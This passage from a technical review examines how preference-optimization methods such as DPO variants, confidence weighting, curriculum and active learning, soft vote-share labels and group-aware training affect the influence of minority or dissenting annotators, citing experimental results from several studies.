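A group whose dissent follows a pattern in the text may keep more of its influence. Luo and colleagues simulated this by concentrating the flipped labels on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference, as an annotator bias might. They measured the angle between each method's learned preference and the true one. In the version where the flips distorted plain DPO most, plain DPO was off by 24 degrees and RW-DPO by 22 degrees at a 20% flip rate, compared with 9 degrees for a model trained on the correct labels. At a 40% flip rate, both methods were off by about 58 degrees.

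Luo and colleagues treat the flipped labels as errors, so for them this result is only a small success. If the labels came from people with a different outlook, the same result would mean that RW-DPO preserved most of those people's influence. RW-DPO would be equally unable to remove a shared bias, such as a taste for flattery, that the first stage had learned.

The first stage matters so much because, according to the theory, reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w fits the data equally well, so the fit alone can't show which set of labels is right. RW-DPO chooses between them by starting from plain DPO and penalising low weights. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that when labels are flipped by a consistent rule, plain DPO can shift towards the flipped labels even if they are a minority, and that RW-DPO then stays near that starting point.

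### Who gains when a model labels its own data

Some methods, such as CW-PO, use a model to generate labels as well as judge them. Researchers have long used such labels, called pseudo-labels, in semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have human labels and many have none.

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, examined which groups benefit when a model also learns from unlabelled examples. They compared a model trained only on the human-labelled examples, a model that also used the unlabelled ones, and an ideal model trained with correct labels for everything. A group's benefit ratio is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that it receives. If a group's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% when correct labels would have brought it to 90%, the ratio is 50%. A negative ratio means the group's accuracy fell.

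They explain that the first model's pseudo-labels are mostly right and act like extra data where that model is accurate, but the next model learns its mistakes where it is inaccurate. In their error bound, the main source of inequality between groups is the first model's error rate for each group, multiplied by the share of the data without human labels.

In experiments with three training methods on images and text, groups with higher initial accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios. In one test with 25 labelled images in each of ten categories, pseudo-labels improved accuracy on cars but left accuracy on dogs low. When half the categories had only 12 labelled images each, accuracy on dogs fell.

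The researchers also trained models to detect toxic comments and measured benefit ratios by the race that a comment mentioned. They began with 400 labelled comments drawn at random, then balanced the groups and doubled the number of labels:

| Comments mentioning | Toxic, 400 labels | Not toxic, 400 labels | Toxic, 800 balanced labels | Not toxic, 800 balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 24.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 3.9% |
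| Black people | 21.8% | −8.3% | 25.0% | 10.7% |
| Latino people | 28.2% | −13.8% | 7.7% | 16.7% |
| White people | −9.6% | 29.5% | 24.0% | 20.0% |

With 400 labels, the model became worse at recognising harmless comments about Black and Latino people and better at recognising toxic ones. The opposite happened for comments about white people. Both changes would happen if the first model associated toxicity with some groups more than others and the pseudo-labels strengthened that association.

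The individual figures are unstable, however. For toxic comments about Black people, the ratio dropped from 21.8% to zero when the researchers balanced the data without adding labels, and rose to 25% when they added them. The overall trend is clearer, as the standard deviation across the eight ratios fell from 19.3 points to 15.3 with balancing and to 7.6 with the extra labels.

These groups differ in what the comments are about, so each comment can still have one correct label. In preference data, groups can also give different answers to the same question. A small model trained on everyone's votes will be most accurate for people with common tastes, and its pseudo-labels will then apply those tastes to pairs that people with other tastes never judged. CW-PO's weights would reduce this effect if the small model's confidence were low on such pairs, but the evidence from contested pairs suggests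 that it often won't be.

### When weights feed on themselves

The risk grows when a model's output determines the weights for its own next round of training. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *TUR-DPO* that pairs the model already favours may then receive larger weights, which makes the model favour them more. They argue that this loop can increase overconfidence and reinforce incorrect behaviour.

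An idealised calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose people split 70–30 on a pair, a model learns from their votes using Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, and the next model learns from labels that the first one draws according to its own probabilities. Each round multiplies the log-odds by 1/(1 − k):

| Labels | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 70% | 71.9% | 84.5% |
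| After two rounds | 70% | 74.0% | 96.7% |
| After three rounds | 70% | 76.2% | 99.9% |
| After ten rounds | 70% | 91.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Long-run level if half of each later round's votes come from people | 70% | 74.1% | 96.0% |

Without the weight, the split persists through any number of rounds. A weight that has little effect in one round removes most of the minority's votes after ten. Fresh human votes stop the drift at 74% when the weight is mild, but they can't offset a strong one. If each model instead always labels its preferred response as the winner, as CW-PO's small model does, the minority's votes on this pair disappear in the first round for any k.

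TUR-DPO itself instead uses a language model to map the claims in each response and how they support one another. It repeats the mapping several times and gives less weight to pairs whose maps vary or contain doubtful claims. Abas and colleagues list conditions under which such weights are safe. For a given pair, the weight should not depend on which response the annotator chose. It should stay within fixed limits and follow a measure of uncertainty that developers have checked against outside data. It should also not come from anything the same training step is changing.

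RW-DPO breaks two of these conditions because it recomputes its weights from the model it is training and makes them depend on the recorded choice. The second violation is hard to avoid, because a method can't correct a wrong label without treating it differently from a right one. But a method that does this can also override a label that reflects an annotator's sincere preference.

Luo and colleagues encountered part of the feedback loop. Margins grow as the model trains, and they grow faster when contradicted pairs are given less weight, so a fixed cut-off would flag more and more of the data. Dividing the margins by their spread prevents this by limiting how many labels lose weight, but it doesn't ensure that those labels are incorrect.

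The loop can also help. Luo and colleagues report that after a second pass over the data, the share of RW-DPO's flags that fell on flipped labels rose from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate. Random flips have no pattern to learn, so a better model's predictions contradict them more reliably. But a better model may learn a shared bias more thoroughly, because that bias is a pattern in the labels.

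Abas and colleagues recommend computing the weights with a frozen or slowly updated copy of the model. Developers should also compare the results with those from random weights, and check whether the weights become more correlated with the model's confidence. A frozen copy stops a bias from growing through the weights, but it keeps whatever bias it had when it was frozen. For example, a frozen reward model that favours long answers will keep favouring them in every round.

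They did not test whether the loop occurs or whether these safeguards prevent it. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, TUR-DPO's score on school mathematics problems fell from 62.8% to 55.9%, a smaller drop than plain DPO's, which fell from 58.7% to 47.6%. Random flips favour no group or style, so this result is weak evidence of how TUR-DPO would handle a bias that builds up over rounds. A more informative experiment would give one group of annotators a consistent preference and measure how much of it remains after each round.

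## Should training favour easy pairs or uncertain ones?

When a model's confidence determines which labels count most, training favours the pairs that are easy for that model. One tradition in machine learning starts with easy examples, while a rival one prioritises examples on which the model is uncertain. Researchers have applied both to preference data. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they define hard pairs differently.

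### Easy first or uncertain first

Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009, presents easy examples first and gradually adds harder ones. The usual reasons, according to Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, are that training can converge faster and the model may generalise better.

A curriculum requires someone to rank the examples by difficulty. Self-paced learning, which M. Pawan Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2010, uses the model's current loss instead. In each round, the model trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold, which rises between rounds. For preference pairs, a threshold of 0.36 admits those the model ranks correctly by more than 0.85. Raising it to 0.69 admits every pair the model ranks correctly, and raising it to 1.21 also admits pairs it ranks backwards by less than 0.85.

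If the loss threshold keeps rising, training eventually includes every pair, but if it stops rising, the method becomes small-loss selection. In the example of cautious and blunt answers, a threshold of 0.69 excludes every vote for bluntness once the model has learned to favour caution. The model then trains only on votes for caution, which widens its margin in favour of caution and raises the loss on the excluded votes. At a margin of 3, that loss is 3.05, and the threshold has to rise above it to include them. A curriculum can therefore delay a minority's votes or remove them, depending on its final threshold.

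In active learning, people label the examples from which the model should learn most. If a model rates two responses equally, any vote will push the margin by 0.50. At a margin of 3, the vote will probably confirm the model's prediction, and the expected push is only 0.09. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common ways to choose examples, which are to take the prompts on which the model's output is most uncertain or the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to even. Unlike confidence weighting, active learning selects examples before anyone labels them, and it could in principle be used to collect a second vote on the same pair.

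### The case for leaving hard pairs out

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. They first checked that difficulty is stable. Across 40 DPO runs with four models and different training data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. To measure difficulty with less compute, they trained models on half the data and recorded the loss on the other half, for each of three random splits.

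They then compared random order, easy-to-hard order and training on only the easier half or so of the data. Performance dropped when the models reached the hard pairs, and the order of the easy pairs made little difference. The benefit came from excluding the hard pairs, so the result supports filtering the data more than ordering it. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback.

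Gao and colleagues doubt that the hard pairs are simply mislabelled, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. But flipping helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If people were evenly split on the pairs, the flipped labels would be as arbitrary as the originals. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels are wrong, but many of the pairs could still be ties or contested.

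Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence that difficulty depends on ability. A 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of a smaller dataset, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. Some pairs that harm a small model evidently help a larger one, which wouldn't happen if they were all errors. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs for it. This counts against letting a small model set the weights for a larger one, as CW-PO does. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also argues that pairs should be selected to suit the particular model.

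Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, compared easy and hard pairs under the assumption that the reward model is always right. Training on pairs with large reward gaps gave better results than training on pairs with small ones, especially for small models, and the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as the full dataset. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. This is consistent with the margin filter of Lin and colleagues, and it shows that easy pairs can be more useful even when no label is biased. However, assuming a single true reward ignores legitimate differences in what people want.

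### Training hard pairs differently

Pang and colleagues accept that DPO handles hard pairs badly, but they object to discarding those pairs. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, because its loss depends only on the difference between them. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs, ordered from easy to hard, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the rest, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. A pair counts as hard if AI ratings of its two responses differ by less than 0.5, which applied to 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback.

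The next table compares both methods with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, followed by the rate corrected for answer length.

| Test and base model | Plain DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 15.5, 18.2 | 25.3, 24.9 | – |
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral | 12.5, 15.1 | 28.9, 27.1 | – |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama | 16.8, 9.4 | 30.4, 8.9 | 36.7, 14.4 |
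| Pang and colleagues, Mistral | 4.7, 5.1 | 5.5, 3.9 | 6.7, 7.7 |

Selective DPO improved the raw win rate in all four rows. In Pang and colleagues' tests, which used a newer judge, this advantage disappeared once they corrected for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses and suggest that bias in the data is the reason. This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping only easy pairs can strengthen a length bias, although neither group compared the easy pairs with a random half of the data.

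MixDPO kept an advantage after the correction, but that advantage depended on the benchmark and the cut-off. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, its Llama model scored 16.6, against 20.4 for plain DPO. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered its length-corrected rate from 14.4 to 6.5, below plain DPO's.

Supervised training could help preserve minority preferences, though Pang and colleagues did not test this. It teaches a model to write each kind of answer about as often as it appears among the chosen responses. If a fifth of the chosen responses are blunt, a model trained long enough will write blunt answers about a fifth of the time. DPO with a small β would instead cause preference collapse, leaving almost no blunt answers. But MixDPO would protect contested pairs only if their ratings were close, and the AI judges that Zhang and colleagues tested often picked a clear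 winner on such pairs.

### Strengthening hard pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) goes further and trains only on hard pairs. It reports that training on the tenth of the data with the smallest implicit margins beat five other selection methods. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues less than it seems to, because a pair with a margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69, which is moderate by their measure. Their hardest pairs are those the model ranks firmly backwards.

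Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (MADPO), keeps every pair but gives more weight to those with small margins under an external reward model. Let h be the reward model's margin in favour of the recorded choice. Below a threshold τ, MADPO multiplies the DPO loss by σ(ch)/σ(h), where c is greater than 1. If the reward model is right, the recorded choice would win a share σ(h) of all votes, and multiplying this share by the weight gives σ(ch). The same calculation for the opposing votes gives σ(−ch). Training therefore proceeds as if the margin were ch, and Rho proves that the model learns this margin. Above the threshold, c is less than 1, which shrinks the learned margin.

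For a threshold of 7 and two of the strengths that Rho tested, the formula gives these results:

| Actual vote | Learned with c up to 2 | Learned with c up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55–45 | 60% | 69% |
| 70–30 | 84% | 97% |
| 90–10 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Strengthening a hard pair thus exaggerates the majority's share. With c = 2, it has the same effect as Zhang and Sabuncu's loss at k = 0.5, although that loss favours labels the model already finds likely. So a method can favour hard pairs and still shrink the minority's share.

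Rho tested MADPO with a 270-million-parameter model that learned to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the responses, and Rho used those scores, with random noise, to choose the preferred response in each pair. The table shows the classifier's average score for the trained models' responses, on a scale from −3 to 3. β-DPO, the closest competitor, adjusts β for each batch of pairs.

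| Training pairs | Plain DPO | β-DPO | MADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the model | 1.62 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| Half of each kind | 1.71 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| A positive response and a real negative review | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.95 |

The advertised 33.3% gain is a rise from 1.67 to 2.23, and it may be weak evidence about hard pairs. True margins in this experiment could not exceed 6, so a threshold of 7 classed nearly every pair as hard, and Rho tried the strongest settings only with that threshold. Aiming for a margin of ch has the same effect as dividing β by c, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. All the methods used β = 0.1, so plain DPO with a smaller β might have done as well. The disagreement in the labels was also only random noise around one classifier's scores, so the data contained no contested pairs.

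### Neither the easiest nor the hardest

Developers who generate their own responses can choose how large the score gap in each pair should be. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the common practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest stops helping, and often does harm, as the number of samples grows from 5 to 200. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between those two responses grows from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations, so the pairs become easier.

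To find a better gap, they marked seven positions in each prompt's range of scores and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. They repeated this for four starting models. The table shows length-corrected win rates when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean.

| Position of rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
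|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 14.8 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 30.9 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 19.5 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| One below | 18.9 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 |
| At the mean | 18.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| One above | 15.9 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 21.9 |

Models did worse when trained on pairs at either extreme. They learned little from pairs with the smallest gap. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They recommend using the highest-scoring of many samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of only five as the rejected one. This implies that a confidence weight that keeps rising with the margin can favour less useful pairs even when nobody disputes the labels. However, the experiment changed the responses in the pairs and did not reweight a fixed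 set.

Using human choices from HH-RLHF, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *RMO* that filtering out ambiguous and apparently noisy pairs helped until about 10% of the data was gone, then started to hurt. They also tried keeping all the data and changing only which pairs were batched together for each update. For a small Llama model, the length-corrected win rate was 49.7% when the pairs in each batch had similar margins, 54.0% when batches were random and 56.4% when margins varied widely within each batch.

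Sorting a curriculum strictly by margin would group pairs with similar margins, and batches like that did worst. The advantage of varied batches also resembles Gooding and Mansoor's finding that models learned some qualities better from pairs with a range of agreement than from high-agreement pairs alone. But Ru and colleagues formed batches using the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, without a reference model. Every extra word lowers a response's log-probability, so this margin depends heavily on length. Varied batches may have worked because they mixed pairs in which the longer response won with pairs in which the shorter one did.

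### What uncertainty can't tell apart

Active learning has also picked the wrong examples. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of selection methods on questions about pictures, with five models and four datasets. None consistently beat random selection, and some did worse, although active learning had greatly reduced the number of labels needed for simpler tasks such as sorting texts by topic.

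The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required outside knowledge or reading small text in the picture. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when several answers were correct. Removing these questions from the pool made active learning more efficient. The underspecified questions resemble contested preference pairs, since labelling either again may only add another valid answer.

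In theory, a learner can avoid this trap by separating epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would reduce, from disagreement among annotators, which more labels would only confirm. Suppose several versions of a model all predict a 50–50 vote on one pair, while on another pair half of them predict 95% for A and half predict 95% for B. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the models disagree with each other only on the second, which shows that they lack information about it. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of their average. The result is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second.

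In practice, Karamcheti and colleagues found that BALD and other methods chose unlearnable questions. Versions of a model can disagree because they lack the ability to solve a problem, and more labels won't fix that.

Choosing uncertain examples also skews the data. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that the training set no longer follows the population distribution, and derives weights that correct for this. In the safety warning example, the shared preference settled at 65% with equal weights and 80% with confidence weights. Suppose the chance of selecting a pair is instead proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who want a warning. Evenly split pairs are then the most likely to be selected, and the shared preference settles at 54%, a distortion in the opposite direction from confidence weighting. Weighting each selected pair in inverse proportion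 to its chance of selection would restore 65%.

Correcting the skew doesn't always help. The same paper found that the skew can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks generalise. According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores the skew. Better average accuracy would not show whose preferences the selected data overrepresents.

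Recent tests on preference data give little reason to spend extra compute on active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection in online DPO with AI judges. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. Its clearest benefit was stability. With one small model and two of the judges, some random-selection runs collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points. Active selection kept accuracy almost unchanged in the same settings.

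However, the method they tested picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The result is therefore about confident pairs on uncertain prompts, and it doesn't show how the evenly balanced pairs described in *CoAct* would have performed.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested uncertainty sampling by training reward models on HH-RLHF. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually came close to the best method, which also favours kinds of pairs not yet covered. Each pair had one fixed label, so no method could collect a second person's label to check whether a pair was contested.

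### Hard pairs and contested pairs

The preference studies measure difficulty in ways that would sort the same data differently:

| Study | What makes a pair hard | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A model trained on other pairs contradicts the label | Mainly AI ratings |
| Pang and colleagues | AI ratings are close | AI ratings |
| Wibisono and colleagues | True rewards are close | A reward model assumed to be right |
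| Rho | External margin is small | One classifier, with random noise |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward scores are close | A reward model |
| Ru and colleagues | Margin stays small after training | One human choice per pair |

None of these studies used several human votes on each pair to define difficulty, so they couldn't separate hard pairs from contested ones. Their results mostly concern how well a model learns from subtle differences in quality as one judge sees them. They support limiting the influence of near-ties in DPO but can't justify discarding pairs on which people disagree.

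The choice of measure also affects which annotators lose influence. Margins tend to be about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, so selecting by margin will keep many contested pairs whether it favours the easy end or the middle. Gao and colleagues' measure also depends on which response the annotator chose, so Selective DPO could drop a dissenting vote as too hard while keeping the majority's vote on the same pair.

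## Which designs use confidence without discarding dissent, and how could they be tested?

A developer with several votes on each pair can use them to set the pair's target margin instead of its weight. Opposing votes then reduce the margin, so a narrow majority teaches the model only a slight preference.

### Vote shares as training targets

Turning votes into a soft label can lose information. For MultiPref, Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie become a label of 62.5% for A. Four ties and a 2–2 split both become 50%, although only the split suggests a contested pair.

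Small panels also produce unreliable shares. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, therefore pull every share towards 50%. If A has v₁ votes and B has v₂, their target is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

With c = 1, a 101–9 vote becomes 91% and a 14–9 vote becomes 60%. A 4–0 vote becomes 83%, so the target margin is 1.61 instead of unlimited.

Cho and colleagues tested this on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which treats upvotes on Reddit comments as votes. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model to its starting model on AlpacaFarm prompts, corrected for length:

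| Target for the winning response | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain DPO) | 55.9% | 24.2% |
| 70% for every pair | 49.8% | 45.2% |
| Adjusted vote share | 56.7% | 49.6% |

For LLaMA, a fixed target of 70% produced most of the improvement, so limiting the margins mattered more than using the vote shares. For Pythia, the fixed target made results worse and the vote shares helped slightly. Upvotes are also a poor substitute for direct votes between two comments, because a reader can upvote both or see only one.

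Some methods that take soft labels still work like confidence weighting. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shrinks a pair's influence as its label approaches 50%, and describes its larger β as an implicit filter. On a dataset of everyday plans, its responses beat GPT-4's in 72% of comparisons, compared with 66% for plain DPO and 36% for training that fits the soft labels exactly. Yet training that fits the labels exactly predicted preferences best on average. The model that supplied the labels also judged the responses, so a model could not score higher by serving people who disagree with that judge.

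Developers who don't have several human votes per pair can get soft labels from an AI judge. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways: asking the judge repeatedly and averaging its answers, asking it for a numerical score, or reading the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. All three measure the judge's uncertainty, which can be low even when people disagree about a pair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions another option, asking human annotators for probabilities instead of choices.

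Soft labels alone do not prevent preference collapse, in which a model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this by training several reward models. They aim for the weighted share of models that prefer answer A to answer B to equal the share of annotators who do. They fit the first model to the vote shares, then train each further model on the difference between the votes and the weighted mix of models trained so far. The method needs no annotator identities or predefined groups, but each added model requires more training compute.

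On four datasets, mixtures of two to four reward models often matched held-out votes better than any single model that always names a winner with certainty. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a model that is certain of A has a squared error of 0.09. But a Bradley-Terry model that gives A a 70% probability has no error, so the comparison does not show that mixtures predict votes better than soft labels. The advantage of a mixture is that developers can train a separate language model on each reward model and so keep the minority's answer available.

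Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward models and keep the mixture approximately calibrated. This could remove the reward models that represent a sincere minority. In the example of cautious and blunt answers, a reward model that favours bluntness disagrees with 80% of votes, and one that favours caution disagrees with 20%. A cut-off at three times the lowest possible disagreement, or 60%, would exclude the model that favours bluntness.

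### Modelling strength and noise

Two recent methods change how sharply the loss responds to a margin. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat β as a random quantity and learn its distribution during training. (Pang and colleagues' MixDPO, which trains easy and hard pairs differently, is unrelated.) The loss averages the predicted probability over possible values of β:

loss = −log average over β of σ(βD)

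Here D is the implicit margin before multiplication by β. If β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, with D = −30, the label pushes the model about half as strongly as in DPO with β = 0.1. Opposing votes on a single pair still balance where the average predicted probability equals the vote share, so the loss does not exaggerate the majority's share. But when pairs share parameters, a vote that the model strongly contradicts has less power to change the model.

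Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for the distribution of β. Two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, contain value-laden prompts. The table shows win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal β | Gamma β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
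| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The log-normal version never did worse than DPO and took only 2% longer to train. The gamma version did much worse on HH-RLHF. On PRISM, both versions raised the average margin in favour of annotators' recorded choices across demographic groups. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models ranked more of a group's pairs as the group did, because a model can also raise the average by widening margins on pairs it already ranks correctly.

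Imai and colleagues say their model describes how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. Khorasani and colleagues reran the log-normal version on HelpSteer3-Preference without fully retuning it, and it won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with DPO.

Khorasani and colleagues' own method estimates a noise scale for each prompt. They train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and each pilot scores the pairs it has not seen. The scale tends to rise where a pilot's margin falls short of the annotators' stated strength of preference, and a larger scale makes the final model less sensitive to those pairs. A small network predicts the scale from features of the prompt.

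This design meets several of *TUR-DPO*'s conditions for safe weights. The scale has fixed limits, treats opposite votes on a prompt alike, and is set before the final training. But nobody has checked whether it measures human uncertainty. Most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, which is too little to separate noise from the difference in quality. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that differences in response length alone can produce different scales, so their best version divides each log-probability ratio by the response's length.

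With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this version won 65.3% of 800 comparisons with DPO, as scored by a Skywork reward model. The same method with a constant scale won 56.6%, so the learned scale seems to help, although each figure comes from one training run. The pilots also require extra work. The experiment barely tests how the method handles dissent, because training used one combined label per pair and the dataset's makers had already removed most disputes.

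That cleaning also explains why Khorasani and colleagues found perfect agreement when stated preferences were strong. They hid one annotator's vote on pairs where the others agreed. The hidden vote matched the others 96.4% of the time when their average strength was at most 1.5 points, and always when it was higher. The dataset keeps only votes within two points of each other. If the others average more than 1.5, at least one of them gave 2 or 3, so no opposing vote can pass the filter.

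### Estimating each annotator's bias

If a developer knows who cast each vote, a model can learn what each annotator tends to favour. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give annotator k a number θₖ for a feature that the developer names in advance, such as length. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ( d + θₖ(f_c − f_r) )

where d is the implicit margin, and f_c and f_r are 1 if the chosen and rejected responses have the feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose an annotator has θ = 1 for length and the model rates two responses equally. If the annotator picks the longer one, the push on the margin is 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.50. If they pick the shorter one, it is 0.73. A choice thus counts for more when the annotator's usual taste does not explain it, whether or not other annotators agree.

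We can estimate from votes how annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Suppose three annotators have biases of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 towards long answers, and length adds nothing to quality. Their votes would look the same if their biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and length added 1.0 to quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if enough annotators have judged the same pairs, the votes determine the biases except for a common offset like this one.

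The developer therefore has to choose the offset. By default, BA-DPO starts all biases at zero and trains from the reference model. In practice, this treats most of the shared taste as bias and keeps the feature about as common as it was. If people favour long answers because they contain more information, the default removes part of a legitimate preference. It also leaves in place any bias in the reference model or in a feature that nobody named. Developers can also set a target, such as equal use of two groups of names.

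To test the method with a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated 60 annotators. Most favoured names associated with women and with Black people, but one class of 20 leaned the other way on race. They also tested length with MultiPref's real votes. The table gives the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Signs with a woman's name | Signs with a Black-associated name | Tokens per answer, MultiPref |
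|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 289 |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 385 |
| BA-DPO | 54.2% | 59.5% | 335 |
| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 390 |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92.3% | 70.2% | – |

Plain DPO turned a moderate shared preference into a near-certain one without confidence weights. BA-DPO prevented most of the shift in signatures and about half of the extra length. Scores from the reward model used as a judge showed no loss of quality once the signatures were removed.

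BA-DPO also accurately estimated the bias of each simulated annotator, including those in the dissenting class. But the language model is given no information about who is asking, so these individual estimates hardly affect its answers. The method is therefore useful against unwanted habits, but it doesn't meet the needs of a minority that wants different answers.

### Protecting groups

Group-DRO and EM-DPO, at the bottom of the table, were designed for disagreement between groups. Group-DRO gives more weight to groups on which the model performs badly, and EM-DPO sorts annotators into types and trains a model for each. Neither does much about a bias that all groups share. In Ferrara and colleagues' implementation, EM-DPO put at least 54 of the 60 annotators into one type and took five times as many training steps as the other methods.

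*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version of this approach. Its algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. The language model then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

They also measured how accurately an ordinary reward model predicts a minority's choices when all votes count equally. With two simulated groups of equal size, it predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, below chance, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%. The minority's loss of accuracy is the baseline for any test of confidence weighting.

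In three tests, each with a pair of simulated groups, MaxMin had higher win rates for both groups than an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of data from each. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 8 percentage points, but each test used only 50 prompts, so one prompt can shift a win rate by two points. Compared with models trained on ten-to-one data, MaxMin's gains for the minority were larger, at 10 to 15 points. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the responses, so the experiment does not show how real groups would react.

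Developers can also measure agreement within groups instead of across everyone. This would help in cases like the Malaysian survey, where a nearly even national vote hid clear preferences on each side. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to answers from the World Values Survey. It describes respondents by 11 attributes, including country, income and religion, and drops an answer if people with identical profiles disagree.

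The resulting 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 48.6% of answers for unfamiliar profiles, about the same as GPT-4o. However, only about a third of the samples shared a profile with another sample. For the rest, the "consensus" came from one person. With fewer attributes, more people would share a profile, but they would disagree more often.

### Errors, group choice and single answers

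Zhang and colleagues found that contested data contains real errors, which is a common objection to keeping dissent. Soft labels preserve the mistaken votes, but with a small β, preference collapse almost completely removes occasional mistakes from the model's answers, along with sincere minority views that are equally rare.

Errors are more harmful when most annotators share them. Soft labels and confidence weights don't help in that case, but checking factual claims before training would. Asking annotators to reconsider their reasons, as in *VariErr NLI*, can remove mistakes while preserving real disagreements.

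Group methods raise the problem of who defines the groups. Someone must choose the number of groups for MaxMin, the features for BA-DPO and the demographic attributes for DVMap. Halpern and colleagues avoid these choices but note that many different populations can produce the same votes, so a reward model in their mixture need not represent any actual group.

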